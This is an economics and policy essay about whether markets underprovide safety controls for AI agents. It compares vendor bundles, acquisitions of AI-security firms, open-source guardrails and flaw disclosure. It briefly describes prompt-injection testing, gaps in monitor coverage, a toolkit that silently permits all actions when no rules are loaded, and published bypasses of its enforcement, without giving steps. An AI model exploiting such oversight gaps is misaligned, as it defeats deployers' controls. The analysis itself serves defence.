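Agent 365's coverage of other companies' agents has grown quickly. At launch, it could import lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms, as a preview feature. By November, Microsoft was rolling out identities in its own directory for agents from 11 outside platforms, including Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and expected to finish in December (Microsoft, 2026). These identities let administrators apply sign-in rules to outside agents and revoke their access.

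These functions are still in preview and vary by platform. On some platforms, Agent 365 also shows what an agent was asked, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. On others, the customer may see little more than the agent's name, owner and tools. Microsoft reports more than 50 million registered agents since May, but that figure doesn't show how many have any of the paid controls.

*Agent 365* (Sanfilippo, 2026), an independent review from July, found that customers often have to do development work to connect their agents, and that Agent 365 can't control or monitor some agent activity. The FAQ's lists of free and paid functions also don't include holding a payment until a clerk approves it or undoing an agent's actions. A retailer would have to build these functions or look for them elsewhere. A small retailer might not need Agent 365, because Microsoft still offers some governance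 features scattered across several other products, as *Agent 365 Not Necessarily Required for Agent Governance* (Sanfilippo, 2026) points out.

### What Amazon and OpenAI include

Other platforms bundle different controls, which tend to build on what each company already sells. Microsoft manages employees' accounts and devices, so it extends those tools to agents. Amazon's AWS runs other companies' software, and its AgentCore controls apply where the agent runs and at the gateway to the agent's tools. OpenAI trains models and provides a toolkit, so many of its controls are components for developers.

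| | Microsoft Agent 365 | AWS AgentCore | OpenAI's toolkit and agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | Tool limits and sign-in rules, in the paid tier | Checks each request at the gateway against the customer's rules | Developer marks which tools need approval |
| Filters | Network filters and protection against data leaks | Checks inputs to tools, models and other agents at the gateway | Developer adds input and output checks |
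| Closed environment | Sold separately, by the hour | Part of the service that runs the agent | Toolkit component |
| Main limit | Uneven coverage of outside agents | Gateway can't check calls that bypass it | Developer must assemble the parts |

For the invoice agent, AWS comes closest to offering a payment limit that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. OpenAI offers the most direct way to hold a payment until a clerk approves it. Microsoft is the most useful of the three for finding agents that staff have installed without telling anyone. A retailer that wants all three controls may have to buy from more than one platform and connect them itself.

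The bundles overlap most on limits and filters. None of them includes a general way to get a payment back.

### Larger firms buy the specialists

Many of the specialists that might have competed with these bundles now belong to larger companies. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight acquisitions. Seven date from 2025 and total just over $2 billion; the eighth is Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence, announced in 2024. The table adds OpenAI's March 2026 agreement to buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems.

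| Buyer | Specialist | Price | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Start a line of AI security products |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million, estimated | Check models for weaknesses |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Manage how companies use AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Guard models and agents while they run |
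| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detect attacks on AI |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitor staff use of AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Filter what goes into and out of models |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Find weaknesses in AI systems |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Not disclosed | Test agents on OpenAI's platform |

The first eight buyers are security companies whose main business isn't selling agents. A filter from Check Point is still independent of the company whose agent it monitors, so these deals weaken outside scrutiny less than OpenAI's purchase does. But they also move the specialist's product into a suite, and its engineers may spend their first year connecting it to the new owner's software instead of improving it.

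According to Forrester, the buyers wanted products and experts, but their main aim was to avoid being the only large vendor with nothing to say about AI security. Founders who sold could avoid the cost of serving many countries with different rules.

Acquisitions can also lead specialists to build more. A founder who doubts that a small company can survive against Microsoft may still start one if Cisco might buy it for $500 million. But the prospect of a sale encourages founders to build what large vendors want to add to their suites. In 2025 vendors mostly wanted filters, monitoring and testing, and no buyer on Forrester's list acquired a company to help customers undo what an agent had done.

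### Whether a platform can test its own agents

Promptfoo's tools attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, for example by planting instructions in a document or trying to make an agent misuse a tool. More than a quarter of the 500 largest US companies used them by the time of the sale, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI planned to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents, and to keep developing Promptfoo's free open-source version.

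Bundling testing into the platform could make agents safer. OpenAI can see more of its own systems than an outside tester can, and it can repeat a test every time a model changes. Customers who would never have hired a tester would get testing as part of the platform. OpenAI also has a good reason to find flaws before attackers do, as long as it can fix them quietly.

A buyer choosing between platforms also needs test results it can believe. Suppose 70 of 100 agents are safe, and an outside test passes all of them along with 6 of the 30 unsafe ones. An agent that passes then has a 92% chance of being safe. A company that tests its own agents can rerun a failed test, pick easier attacks or keep a bad result private. If 18 of the 30 unsafe agents pass as a result, the chance falls to about 80%. Buyers who can't rule this out will discount even an honest company's results, so an honest company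 has reason to use outside testers.

The July break-in at Hugging Face began in tests that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover, which suggests that choosing what to examine can matter as much as honesty. An outside tester might also have missed that gap, but would have had no stake in OpenAI's decision about where to look.

Keeping Promptfoo's code open helps because customers can run the tests themselves, including on agents from OpenAI's rivals, and anyone can inspect what the tests measure. But OpenAI still decides which attacks its engineers add and how much time they spend supporting competitors' models. A sensible buyer would use a platform's own tests to find faults during development, but rely on outside results when deciding which platform to trust.

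### What buyers gain from a bundle

Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* promotes bundling on the grounds that customers don't want "multiple tools stitched together". This is a sales pitch, but combining separate tools does cost money. A retailer that buys a filter, an identity system and a monitoring tool from three vendors has to connect them, keep them working after updates and find out which one failed when something goes wrong. If that takes an employee two days a month at $500 a day, it costs $12,000 a year on top of the price of the products.

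A single supplier can also solve some of the problems caused by split responsibility. A platform that owns the toolkit, the database and the login system can record the whole sequence from email to changed account number, and gets the full benefit.

Defaults matter as well, because many customers never change them. Agent 365 lets administrators apply ready-made security templates when they admit a new agent, so the agent starts with restrictions that a busy IT department might never have written. Extending a control to one more customer costs the platform very little, while a specialist has to find and persuade each one.

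A large platform even has a reason to reduce harm to outsiders, since many of them are its customers too. If the retailer and its suppliers all use Microsoft, a false invoice sent by the retailer's agent hurts several Microsoft customers. A platform whose agents keep causing such trouble will also find it harder to sell more agents. Microsoft and OpenAI both want companies to give agents work that employees now do, which requires some trust.

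### Where a platform's interests diverge from its customers'

A platform gains less from a control that makes it easy for customers to leave. Miller compares Microsoft's plan for agent identities to its earlier success with Active Directory, which companies used to manage employees' accounts and which also made Windows hard to abandon. Microsoft now aims for its directory to hold the identity of every agent a company uses.

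Microsoft has put a lot of work into covering agents from its rivals Amazon, Google and OpenAI, because this makes its own console more valuable. It has less reason to make the rules customers write there easy to move to a competitor's console. The retailer may end up seeing all its agents in one console but having to rewrite every rule if it switches to another. Shared runtime hooks, which are fixed points where any vendor's software can inspect or block an agent's action, would make switching easier. Microsoft also publishes an open-source toolkit of agent controls.

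Controls that restrict the platform's own products raise a similar conflict. A company that earns money when customers use its assistant has reasons both to offer and to withhold a setting that stops the assistant from reading email. When Microsoft introduced tools for blocking agents on employees' computers, it started with OpenClaw, an agent from outside the company. That may only reflect how popular and risky OpenClaw was, and Microsoft planned to extend its discovery of local agents to its own GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code.

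Bundling also lets a platform move a control from one package to another. Microsoft's Defender security products used to include threat detection for agents built on two Microsoft platforms. schneider.im's *Microsoft Agent 365* describes these protections as free during their public preview. From July 1, 2026, Microsoft required an Agent 365 license for most of them, and customers without one were to lose access. Some customers with a license also had to rewrite their rules in a new system, because existing Agent 365 rules that blocked suspicious behavior would stop blocking that day. Anyone who missed the notice could have wrongly believed that a rule still protected them.

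### The dispute over Microsoft's paid logs

Microsoft had already faced a public dispute over reserving a safety control for its more expensive licenses. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China stole email from Microsoft customers, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department detected the intrusion in June because it had paid for a premium license whose logs recorded access to individual messages. Customers on cheaper licenses didn't have these logs, so they couldn't have detected the intrusion the same way or easily checked what the hackers had read.

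Microsoft was partly responsible for the breach. The hackers had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to forge proof of identity. Customers were therefore paying extra for the evidence they needed to detect a breach of Microsoft's systems. Senator Ron Wyden compared this to selling a car and then charging more for seat belts.

The detailed logs also protected people who hadn't paid for them, because once the State Department raised the alarm, Microsoft could investigate and warn other victims. A customer deciding whether to buy the premium license had no reason to count that benefit. A defender of the old pricing could still argue that detailed logs cost money to store and that many customers never read them.

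About a week after the breach became public in July 2023, Microsoft agreed to include more of these logs in standard licenses at no extra charge and to extend the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days. It had worked out the change with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In February 2024, the fuller logs became available to all federal agencies that used Microsoft's audit service. That April, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the breach, recommended that cloud companies provide such logging by default at no extra charge.

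Public pressure changed what the bundle contained within days, which years of competition had not done. But that pressure came only after a breach of government email, and the agreement covered people's mailboxes rather than agents. Microsoft's FAQ for Agent 365 lists audit logs of agent activity, in the same words, both among the functions every cloud customer gets and among those that require a paid license.

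## Is this a market failure or a young market?

Externalities, divided responsibility, poor information and bundling can each keep a useful control off the market. But a product can also be missing for reasons that need no correction, so its absence doesn't prove underprovision.

### Good reasons for a product to be missing

A safety control may be missing because demand for it is still too small. Suppose a tool for undoing agents' actions costs $3 million to develop and would be worth $20,000 to each customer. With 100 customers, it would create only $2 million of value, so society is better off without it until demand grows. With 500 customers, it would create $10 million, enough to justify developing it. Checks on other companies' agents may be missing for this reason, because few companies need them yet.

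The technology may also be changing too fast for vendors to commit to a design. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. *Three identity vendors shipped the same agent access pattern in eight days* (2026), a post by the login software company WorkOS, reports that the protocol's July 2026 version began phasing out one way for agents to register with a service in favor of another. A vendor that built its product around the old method now has to rework it, so waiting might have been sensible.

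Some controls may never suit a standard product. A retailer might be able to cancel an order with one click at one supplier but have to phone another, and only its staff know which suppliers need a call. If a vendor has to do months of custom work for each customer, the retailer may do better to build the control itself.

Some controls cost more than the harm they prevent. In *Who's to Protect Cyberspace?*, Coyne and Leeson point out that the efficient number of security breaches isn't zero, because it would be wasteful to spend $1 million to stop an attack that would do $500,000 of damage.

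A skeptic can add that vendors are already looking for gaps to fill. Companies that spent about $2 billion on AI security specialists in 2025 would presumably want to sell a profitable control that nobody else offers.

### When ignoring security advice makes sense

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people are behaving rationally when they ignore advice about passwords, suspicious links and browser warnings, although security experts often call them lazy. The advice takes up everyone's time every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

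Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Valuing time at twice the US minimum wage, Herley put the cost of that checking at $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' time. Adding the stolen money, about $60 million a year or 33 cents per online adult, hardly changes the comparison.

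The same reasoning applies to a clerk who approves an agent's payments. If the clerk spends 30 seconds on each of 120,000 invoices a year, at $30 an hour, the approvals cost $30,000. If unapproved payments carry a 1% chance a year of a $1 million fraud, the expected loss is only $10,000, so approving every invoice costs more than it saves. Approving only the 1,200 payments to recently changed accounts would cost $300 and might stop most of the fraud.

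Herley argues that users gain little from following security advice, partly because banks usually refund stolen money. That makes it rational for users to ignore the advice, but it doesn't show that the advice is worthless, since the bank still loses the money. This externality is a reason to expect too little security. Herley's separate claim that following the advice is a greater burden than all the harm it could prevent is an argument that security isn't underprovided.

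The second claim depends on good figures. Herley acknowledged that nobody knew how often most attacks succeeded, and that much of the advice has some benefit. The direct losses also leave out costs such as support calls. Herley estimated that it would cost Wells Fargo $48 million if a tenth of its customers needed help resetting their passwords. For agents, the argument counts most against controls that need constant human attention. It counts less against a payment limit, which takes some effort to set up but almost none per invoice.

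### Legal doubts about monitoring

In comments to NIST, the US standards institute, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued that companies record too little of what their agents do because unclear law leaves them unsure which records they may keep.

ICLE gives the example of a hospital whose agent helps process insurance claims. The hospital needs detailed logs to detect prompt injection and billing errors, but those logs can contain health information that privacy law requires it to use sparingly. A software company whose agent works in many customers' systems may have to apply a different deletion deadline to the same log for each customer.

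The US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, but it also ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. ICLE argues that companies will tend to keep too few logs, because missing logs cause scattered losses that are hard to trace, while excessive logs can give someone a specific violation to sue over. It expects smaller deployers to cut back most, because they can't spread the legal costs as widely.

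If ICLE is right, the law, rather than the market, causes the shortage, and sales growth alone won't end it. ICLE wants NIST to define which records are needed for security, and prefers such definitions to detailed technical mandates. It also accepts that some restrictions protect people, such as limits on using security logs to judge employees' performance.

ICLE's evidence comes mostly from other fields. It cites research finding that when uncertainty is greater, a change in demand has about half as much effect on firms' investment in the first year. ICLE doesn't measure how much logging of agents companies have given up. Legal risk also doesn't easily explain the missing logs in Wei's sample of agent projects, since a developer who publishes code with a logging option doesn't hold the deployer's data.

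### Security without mandates

Coyne and Leeson argued around 2004 that private parties can supply a good deal of security even when outsiders get much of the benefit. A supplier doesn't need to capture all the benefit, only enough to cover its costs. If a control costs a retailer $100,000 and saves it $120,000, the retailer will buy it even if outsiders gain another $400,000 for free.

Coyne and Leeson describe free email services that scan for viruses and make their money from advertising. Microsoft also set aside $5 million to reward people who helped catch virus writers. Similarly, Okta includes basic agent sign-on in its main product, which may lead customers to the paid version.

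These examples show that markets supply some security, but they don't show that it's enough. Coyne and Leeson concede that donations at the time were too small to protect the whole internet. They also argue that no outsider can calculate the right amount of security, so governments can't know how much to require. But without knowing the right amount, nobody can show that the market supplies it.

### What each explanation predicts

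The explanations lead to different expectations about which gaps will close, and when.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Young market | Products appear as more companies use agents | The gap remains long after demand is large |
| Control not worth its cost | Firms decline it even when they bear the whole loss | Such firms buy it as soon as someone offers it |
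| Legal uncertainty | Logging increases once the rules are clear | Clear rules make no difference |
| Harm to outsiders | A gap remains however large the market grows | Firms buy the control with no outside pressure |
| Divided responsibility | Controls that one company can run alone arrive first | Controls that need several companies arrive as quickly |
| Value hard to demonstrate | The gap shrinks once buyers have good tests | Good tests appear and sales don't change |
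| Bundling | Controls stop at the platform's edge | Platforms cover rivals' agents equally well |

Growth could weaken the prediction about outsiders, because it can spread development costs over more customers and make a control cheap enough for more firms to buy. But it doesn't make those firms consider other people's losses. *The Potential for Underinvestment in Internet Security* (Garcia and Horowitz, 2006) models internet providers deciding whether to pay for better protection against a major attack. In the model, each provider considers only the revenue it could gain or lose, while the public could lose the much larger value of being online.

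Under the formula, if the better protection withstands 90% of attacks, providers may underinvest once the public value exceeds 5.5 times the revenue at stake. More competition makes the problem worse. In one numerical example, the most a provider would spend on an upgrade over five years falls from $12 million with two competitors to about $6 million with four. This result is theoretical, and Garcia and Horowitz noted that empirical evidence of such a market failure was lacking.

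### Agent identity filled in quickly

The history of agent identity supports the young-market view. In September 2025, Okta had only a roadmap, with early customer access to its first agent features planned for January 2026 (Okta, 2025). Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, was still in public preview in late 2025. It became generally available in April 2026, according to the release note in Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Okta's full product followed in May, and in August Okta added the basic version to its core plans, 11 months after publishing the roadmap.

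Competitors soon followed. WorkOS counts three, Okta, Auth0 and Descope, that released the same method of agent access within eight days. Okta has owned Auth0 since 2021, so these were two companies, but they built on an open protocol that others could also adopt.

Other explanations fit this history too. A company that gives its agents separate identities gets much of the benefit itself, so one wouldn't expect externalities to create a large gap. Vendors could also extend login products they already sold.

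Bundling is a weaker explanation, because identities now work beyond the platforms that issue them. Microsoft, for example, publishes instructions for connecting agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Some vendors still have an advantage, however. Okta's free version covers only agents that support Cross App Access, a protocol whose design Okta initially led. In August, Anthropic released company-managed logins for Claude's connections to other software, with Okta as the only supported identity provider.

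### Revocation and reversal stop at the company's edge

By August 2025, companies had an urgent reason to want access tokens revoked faster. Attackers had stolen tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool that connected to customers' other software, and used them to copy customer data. Okta counts about 700 organizations whose systems accepted the stolen tokens and had no shared way to learn that the tokens were compromised. Drift revoked its credentials on August 20, but Cloudflare, one of the victims, didn't hear about the theft until August 23.

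A technical standard for such warnings was ready within weeks. On September 16, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final specifications that let one company's system notify another's of a security event, such as the end of a login session. Eight organizations tested them together in October, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025).

Adoption has been slower. Google Workspace (2025) announced in September a closed beta that could receive these warnings, and WorkOS still described it as a closed beta in 2026. Okta could send them by then. Keycloak, an open-source login system, had added an experimental sender in May but hadn't finished its receiver. Okta's own off switch for agents works across the systems a customer has connected to it, but it can't stop an agent from using a supplier's separate system that still accepts it.

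Agent identity also requires cooperation between companies, yet Okta already lists 14 products with ready-made support for Cross App Access. The difference may be that an app can win business from large customers by accepting properly identified agents, while responding to another company's warnings brings in fewer new sales. That explanation would fit the argument about divided responsibility, but the specifications are little more than a year old, so adoption may just need more time.

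Tools for reversing an agent's actions have a similar history. Rubrik announced what it called the first one in August 2025, and the backup company Veeam had a competing product by March 2026. *Veeam's 'Agent Commander'* (Kerravala, 2026) describes that product's "precision 'undo'". Cohesity expected to release another with ServiceNow later in 2026. In August 2026, the research firm Gartner listed "AI agent action rollback" as an emerging category. Vendors are therefore starting to fill the gap in recovery tools, as the young-market view predicts, though Gartner warned buyers to distinguish announcements from demonstrated results.

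These products mostly restore data and settings that the customer controls. Cayosoft's rollback product, for example, covers Microsoft's directories and several related Microsoft services. The technology can't reverse sent messages, completed payments or actions in outside systems that have no undo function, according to a Gartner report that Cayosoft (2026) quotes while promoting its product.

tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, explains why crossing that boundary is so difficult. A text editor can undo a change because it controls the whole document. An agent that books a delivery, updates a customer's record and sends a message has called three vendors' systems, each with its own rules about what it can take back. Engineers have studied this problem for about thirty years, so it is much older than the market for agents.

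Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, observe that agents' transactions cross platform boundaries but platforms' controls don't. Divided control explains this better than bundling does, because independent backup companies run into the same boundary without owning a platform. Even a large, mature market may not supply a way to undo completed payments.

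### What deployers say in surveys

Several surveys in 2026 found that companies were unhappy with their AI controls. In the largest, reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The article doesn't name a sponsor, but the only executive it quotes runs Avanade, a technology consultancy.

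According to Pogorelec, 87% of respondents said their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control how it uses AI. That is a paraphrase of the survey, and "better" is ambiguous. The same share said AI projects need faster authorization, so some respondents may have wanted fewer delays more than stricter controls. The survey also covered chatbots, prediction software and older kinds of automation as well as agents.

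The figure was 90% at companies with revenue below $5 billion and 70% at larger ones, which implies that roughly 85% of the answers came from the smaller group. Larger companies may be more satisfied because they can afford to build what they need. A small retailer wouldn't have been in the sample.

*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes AWS's interviews with executives. Some of their companies applied approval processes designed for six-month projects to work that took days, and some teams had stopped asking for permission. As Herley would predict, people may avoid a control that takes too much time.

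| Survey | Sponsor or publisher | Sample | What it asked about or found | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanson Bourne | Apparently Avanade | 3,600 decision-makers at large companies | 87% need better approval, monitoring and control | "Better" may mean faster |
| Reimagine 2026 | AWS, which sells agent controls | 154 executives at 128 organizations | Slow approvals push some AI use out of sight | Interviews, not a representative sample |
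| AI Agents at Work 2026 | Okta, which sells agent identity | Not stated in Okta's announcement | 34% apply the same controls to agents as to people | Agents may need different controls |
| State of AI 2026 | Deloitte, a consultancy | 3,235 business leaders | 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents | "Mature" is a judgment |

Okta cites the Deloitte figure in its marketing. Such findings would help all four organizations sell their products or advice. This may affect which questions they ask and which results they publicize, though it doesn't make the answers false.

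Even a perfect survey of dissatisfaction wouldn't measure underprovision, because respondents don't have to pay for the controls they say they want. Suppose 87 of 100 companies want a better control that costs $100,000 to supply to each, but only 20 would gain more than that from it, and outsiders would gain nothing. If those 20 buy it, the other 67 remain dissatisfied even though the market has supplied the right amount. Surveys can also understate the problem. A deployer may be satisfied with a control that leaves its suppliers exposed, and none of these surveys asked the suppliers.

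### What data would decide the matter

To tell whether the market underprovides a control, researchers would need to know what companies will pay for it and who bears the losses it would prevent. Suppose an off switch that works across several vendors costs $60,000 a year to supply, and a typical deployer would pay at most $40,000, so nobody buys it. The market is underproviding the switch if it would also save outsiders $50,000, but if it would save them nothing, the switch isn't worth its cost. Researchers can't tell which is true from sales figures alone, because sales are zero in both cases.

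A vendor could measure willingness to pay by offering the same control to similar companies at randomly chosen prices. Estimating the benefit to outsiders would require the number of agents in use and incident records that divide each loss between the deployer and everyone else. Public incident reports don't provide this information.

Changes in the rules could help distinguish between some of the explanations. If one country made deployers pay for harm to outsiders and their purchases of network limits then rose faster than in similar countries, that would support the externality argument. If logging rose after NIST defined which records security requires, with no change in liability, that would support ICLE's argument. If sales of one type of control rose after a trusted public test for it became available, that would suggest poor information had been holding them back.

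Companies could run a joint revocation drill every six months to measure how long a canceled credential keeps working at each vendor. If the number of agents tripled over a few years and those times barely fell, it would be hard to keep attributing slow revocation to a young market.

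## What open-source projects supply

A retailer that can't buy a control may still be able to download one for free. Open-source software has a license that lets anyone read, use and change its code. Much of what is needed to build an agent's controls is open source, often released by companies that could have charged for it.

### Why companies give controls away

Suppose 1,000 firms would each gain $2,000 from a tool that costs $500,000 to build. The total benefit is $2 million, but no firm will spend $500,000 to gain $2,000. If 250 of them paid $2,000 each, they would cover the cost, but every firm would rather be one of the 750 that pay nothing.

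A vendor could build the tool and charge for it, but it would also have to spend money finding and persuading customers. If demonstrations, contracts and support cost $1,600 per customer, a price of $2,000 leaves only $400 per customer for development, or $400,000 from 1,000 customers.

Suppose a platform would earn $600,000 more from related sales, such as cloud computing, if firms had the tool. It can build the tool, give it away and still gain $100,000. If the related sales were worth only $450,000, the platform wouldn't build it, even though the firms would still benefit by four times the cost. Whether a control is free therefore depends partly on what its potential sponsors sell.

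*The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) describes companies that live "symbiotically" with free code by selling products or services that go with it. IBM, which built a consulting business around open source, reportedly spent more than $1 billion on such projects in 2001. Lerner and Tirole expect these subsidies to stay limited because a sponsor's rivals also benefit. If half of the $600,000 in extra sales went to other platforms, the tool would no longer pay for itself.

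Some individual programmers contribute to fix a problem they face at work, and others to build a reputation. Lerner and Tirole cite a study of 147 contributors to Apache, the web server software. Those who reached a high rank in its organization earned 14 to 29% more, whether or not their jobs involved Apache, while the number of contributions made little difference to pay.

Sharing an improvement also reduces the work of maintaining it. A company that keeps an improvement to itself has to add it again each time the project releases a new version. If the project accepts the improvement, other people help maintain it.

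### Free controls for actions, text and code

Microsoft released a broad collection of free agent controls in April 2026. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes its seven packages. The main one checks each action against the deployer's rules before the agent carries it out. Others give agents cryptographically verifiable identities, shut them down in an emergency, or coordinate multi-step tasks. Developers can add a compensating action to undo each step. The toolkit therefore includes controls for stopping agents and undoing their actions, which vendors rarely sell.

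The toolkit works with agents built in several competing frameworks, and its core doesn't require a Microsoft cloud service. But Microsoft recommends its own cloud, Azure, as the fastest way to put the toolkit into production. This fits the example of the platform with related sales.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a library for checking what goes into and comes out of a model. A developer writes rules about what the agent may discuss and chooses checks for attacks or leaks. Some of these checks send the text to a second model. NVIDIA offers a supported version in its paid business software. It also sells the chips that many such models run on, so it can gain when customers run more checks.

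Firecracker runs code in a small virtual machine that starts in about an eighth of a second. Amazon's AWS built it for its own cloud services and began with code that Google had released for Chrome OS. A retailer could use it as the sandbox for invoice attachments.

| | Agent Governance Toolkit | NeMo Guardrails | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Microsoft | NVIDIA | AWS |
| License | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
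| Evidence of use | About 6,180 GitHub stars, but no cited production deployments | NVIDIA has named Lowe's, the US home-improvement chain, as a user | Runs code for customers of AWS's Lambda service |
| Left to the deployer | Write the rules, connect them to the agent, respond to alerts | Choose the checks, run the models behind them, handle false alarms | Prepare the system that runs inside, limit its network access, install fixes |

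Both licenses let companies use the code in commercial products. The evidence of use is uneven. The figures for Microsoft's toolkit come from *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, and a star only means that a GitHub user bookmarked the project. Outside testers published 15 ways to get around the toolkit's enforcement, although they considered its design sound on paper. Firecracker has much stronger evidence, but AWS has specialists to run it and the retailer probably doesn't.

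### What the deployer still has to do

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* openly states that the toolkit checks actions one at a time, so it doesn't detect attacks made up of several permitted actions. The invoice agent is vulnerable to such an attack if it is allowed to both change account numbers and pay approved suppliers, and the retailer has to spot that combination itself.

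If a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard still shows the agent as "governed", according to the same document, which predates version 4.0. A strict mode blocks everything the rules don't explicitly permit, but then someone has to list every permitted action. The toolkit's logs record whether it allowed an action but not whether the action succeeded, so the retailer needs the bank's records to know whether a payment arrived.

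Eykholt and colleagues found similar problems with sandboxes in the two commercial products they tested. Both ran agents' code in containers, a technology anyone can use for free. One product's container could still reach internal storage that held copies of customers' code. The other's allowed connections to any address on the internet and kept some files from one session to the next. Eykholt and colleagues recommend using accounts with few privileges, limiting connections to a short list of network destinations, and removing leftover credentials and unnecessary tools. A developer has to do all of this for each product.

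OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. As of February 2026, it could run its tools in hardened containers, but its main session ran outside them by default. Its permission rules applied at four levels, and the order of priority among them was complicated, so users could easily write a rule that didn't do what they intended.

This work can cost more than the control is worth. In the earlier example, each firm gains $2,000 from the free tool. If an employee costs $500 a day and needs more than four days to install it, the firm is better off without it.

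Monitoring and response cost far more. Paying someone $10 an hour to be on call for all the hours outside a 40-hour week costs about $67,000 a year, and downloading an off switch doesn't reduce that cost.

Companies also duplicate much of each other's work. When Microsoft wrote a shared specification for agent rules, it found that customers had been patching together their own filters and checks, and said that "every team had built some versions of this." Even a small change can require a programmer. Rubinlake points out that changing a rule in the toolkit means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result, so a purchasing manager who wants to lower a payment limit has to ask the engineers.

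If a free control fails, the deployer usually has nobody to hold responsible. The MIT and Apache licenses both provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. Paid vendors often disclaim much of the same liability, as Grigg observed, but they can lose a customer and may have promised support. Some companies sell support for free software, but buying it means paying part of the cost the deployer hoped to avoid.

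### Maintenance and the Heartbleed flaw

After a free tool is built, someone has to keep fixing it. This maintenance is a second public good that firms would rather leave to others. Reputation may not motivate this work much, because Lerner and Tirole expect it to motivate programmers more when others can see their work, and few people notice when someone fixes a flaw.

OpenSSL shows how little money an important project can attract. It is a free library that encrypts connections for websites and many other programs. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and about half a million websites were vulnerable.

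At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. The project earned most of its income from consulting, which took time away from maintenance. Banks and online shops depended on the code, and any of them could have assumed that somebody else was checking it.

Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, organized a fund for neglected software. Thirteen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, at least $3.9 million in all. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside review of the code. The companies could easily have afforded this earlier, but before Heartbleed the danger of leaving the work to others was much harder to see.

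More money didn't solve the problem permanently, because the workload grew too. In August 2026, the OpenSSL team said its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). If each message takes three hours to handle, the work grew from 27 hours a month to 210, which is more than one full-time job.

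### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI models have made it much cheaper to find flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its models to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public record of them.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined that record in November. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received but that were not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The record also contained 1,654 duplicates.

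The figure of 217 undercounts the fixes. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws, including those whose maintainers released a fix without replying to the report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two figures and finds that VulnCheck used a narrower category. Anthropic's own totals still show that the backlog has grown since May, when Coopersmith (2026) quoted the earlier totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

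| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. The share of reports patched doubled, but the number unpatched tripled. Not all of those 4,458 reports describe real, open flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, some at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers had also had little time to address the newest reports.

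Maintainers spend much of their time sorting real flaws from false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 25 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Stenberg had ended curl's cash rewards for reports in January because people were submitting so many poor ones written with AI. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, according to Cornelißen.

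People who find flaws could do more of this work before reporting them. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks every finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% now have fixes. The sample is small and the figures are Cornelißen's own, but they suggest that flaws are fixed more often when the reports are better. Checking is slow, though, even with Anthropic's resources. By November, the outside firms Anthropic hires had reviewed about one in six of its 37,966 candidate flaws.

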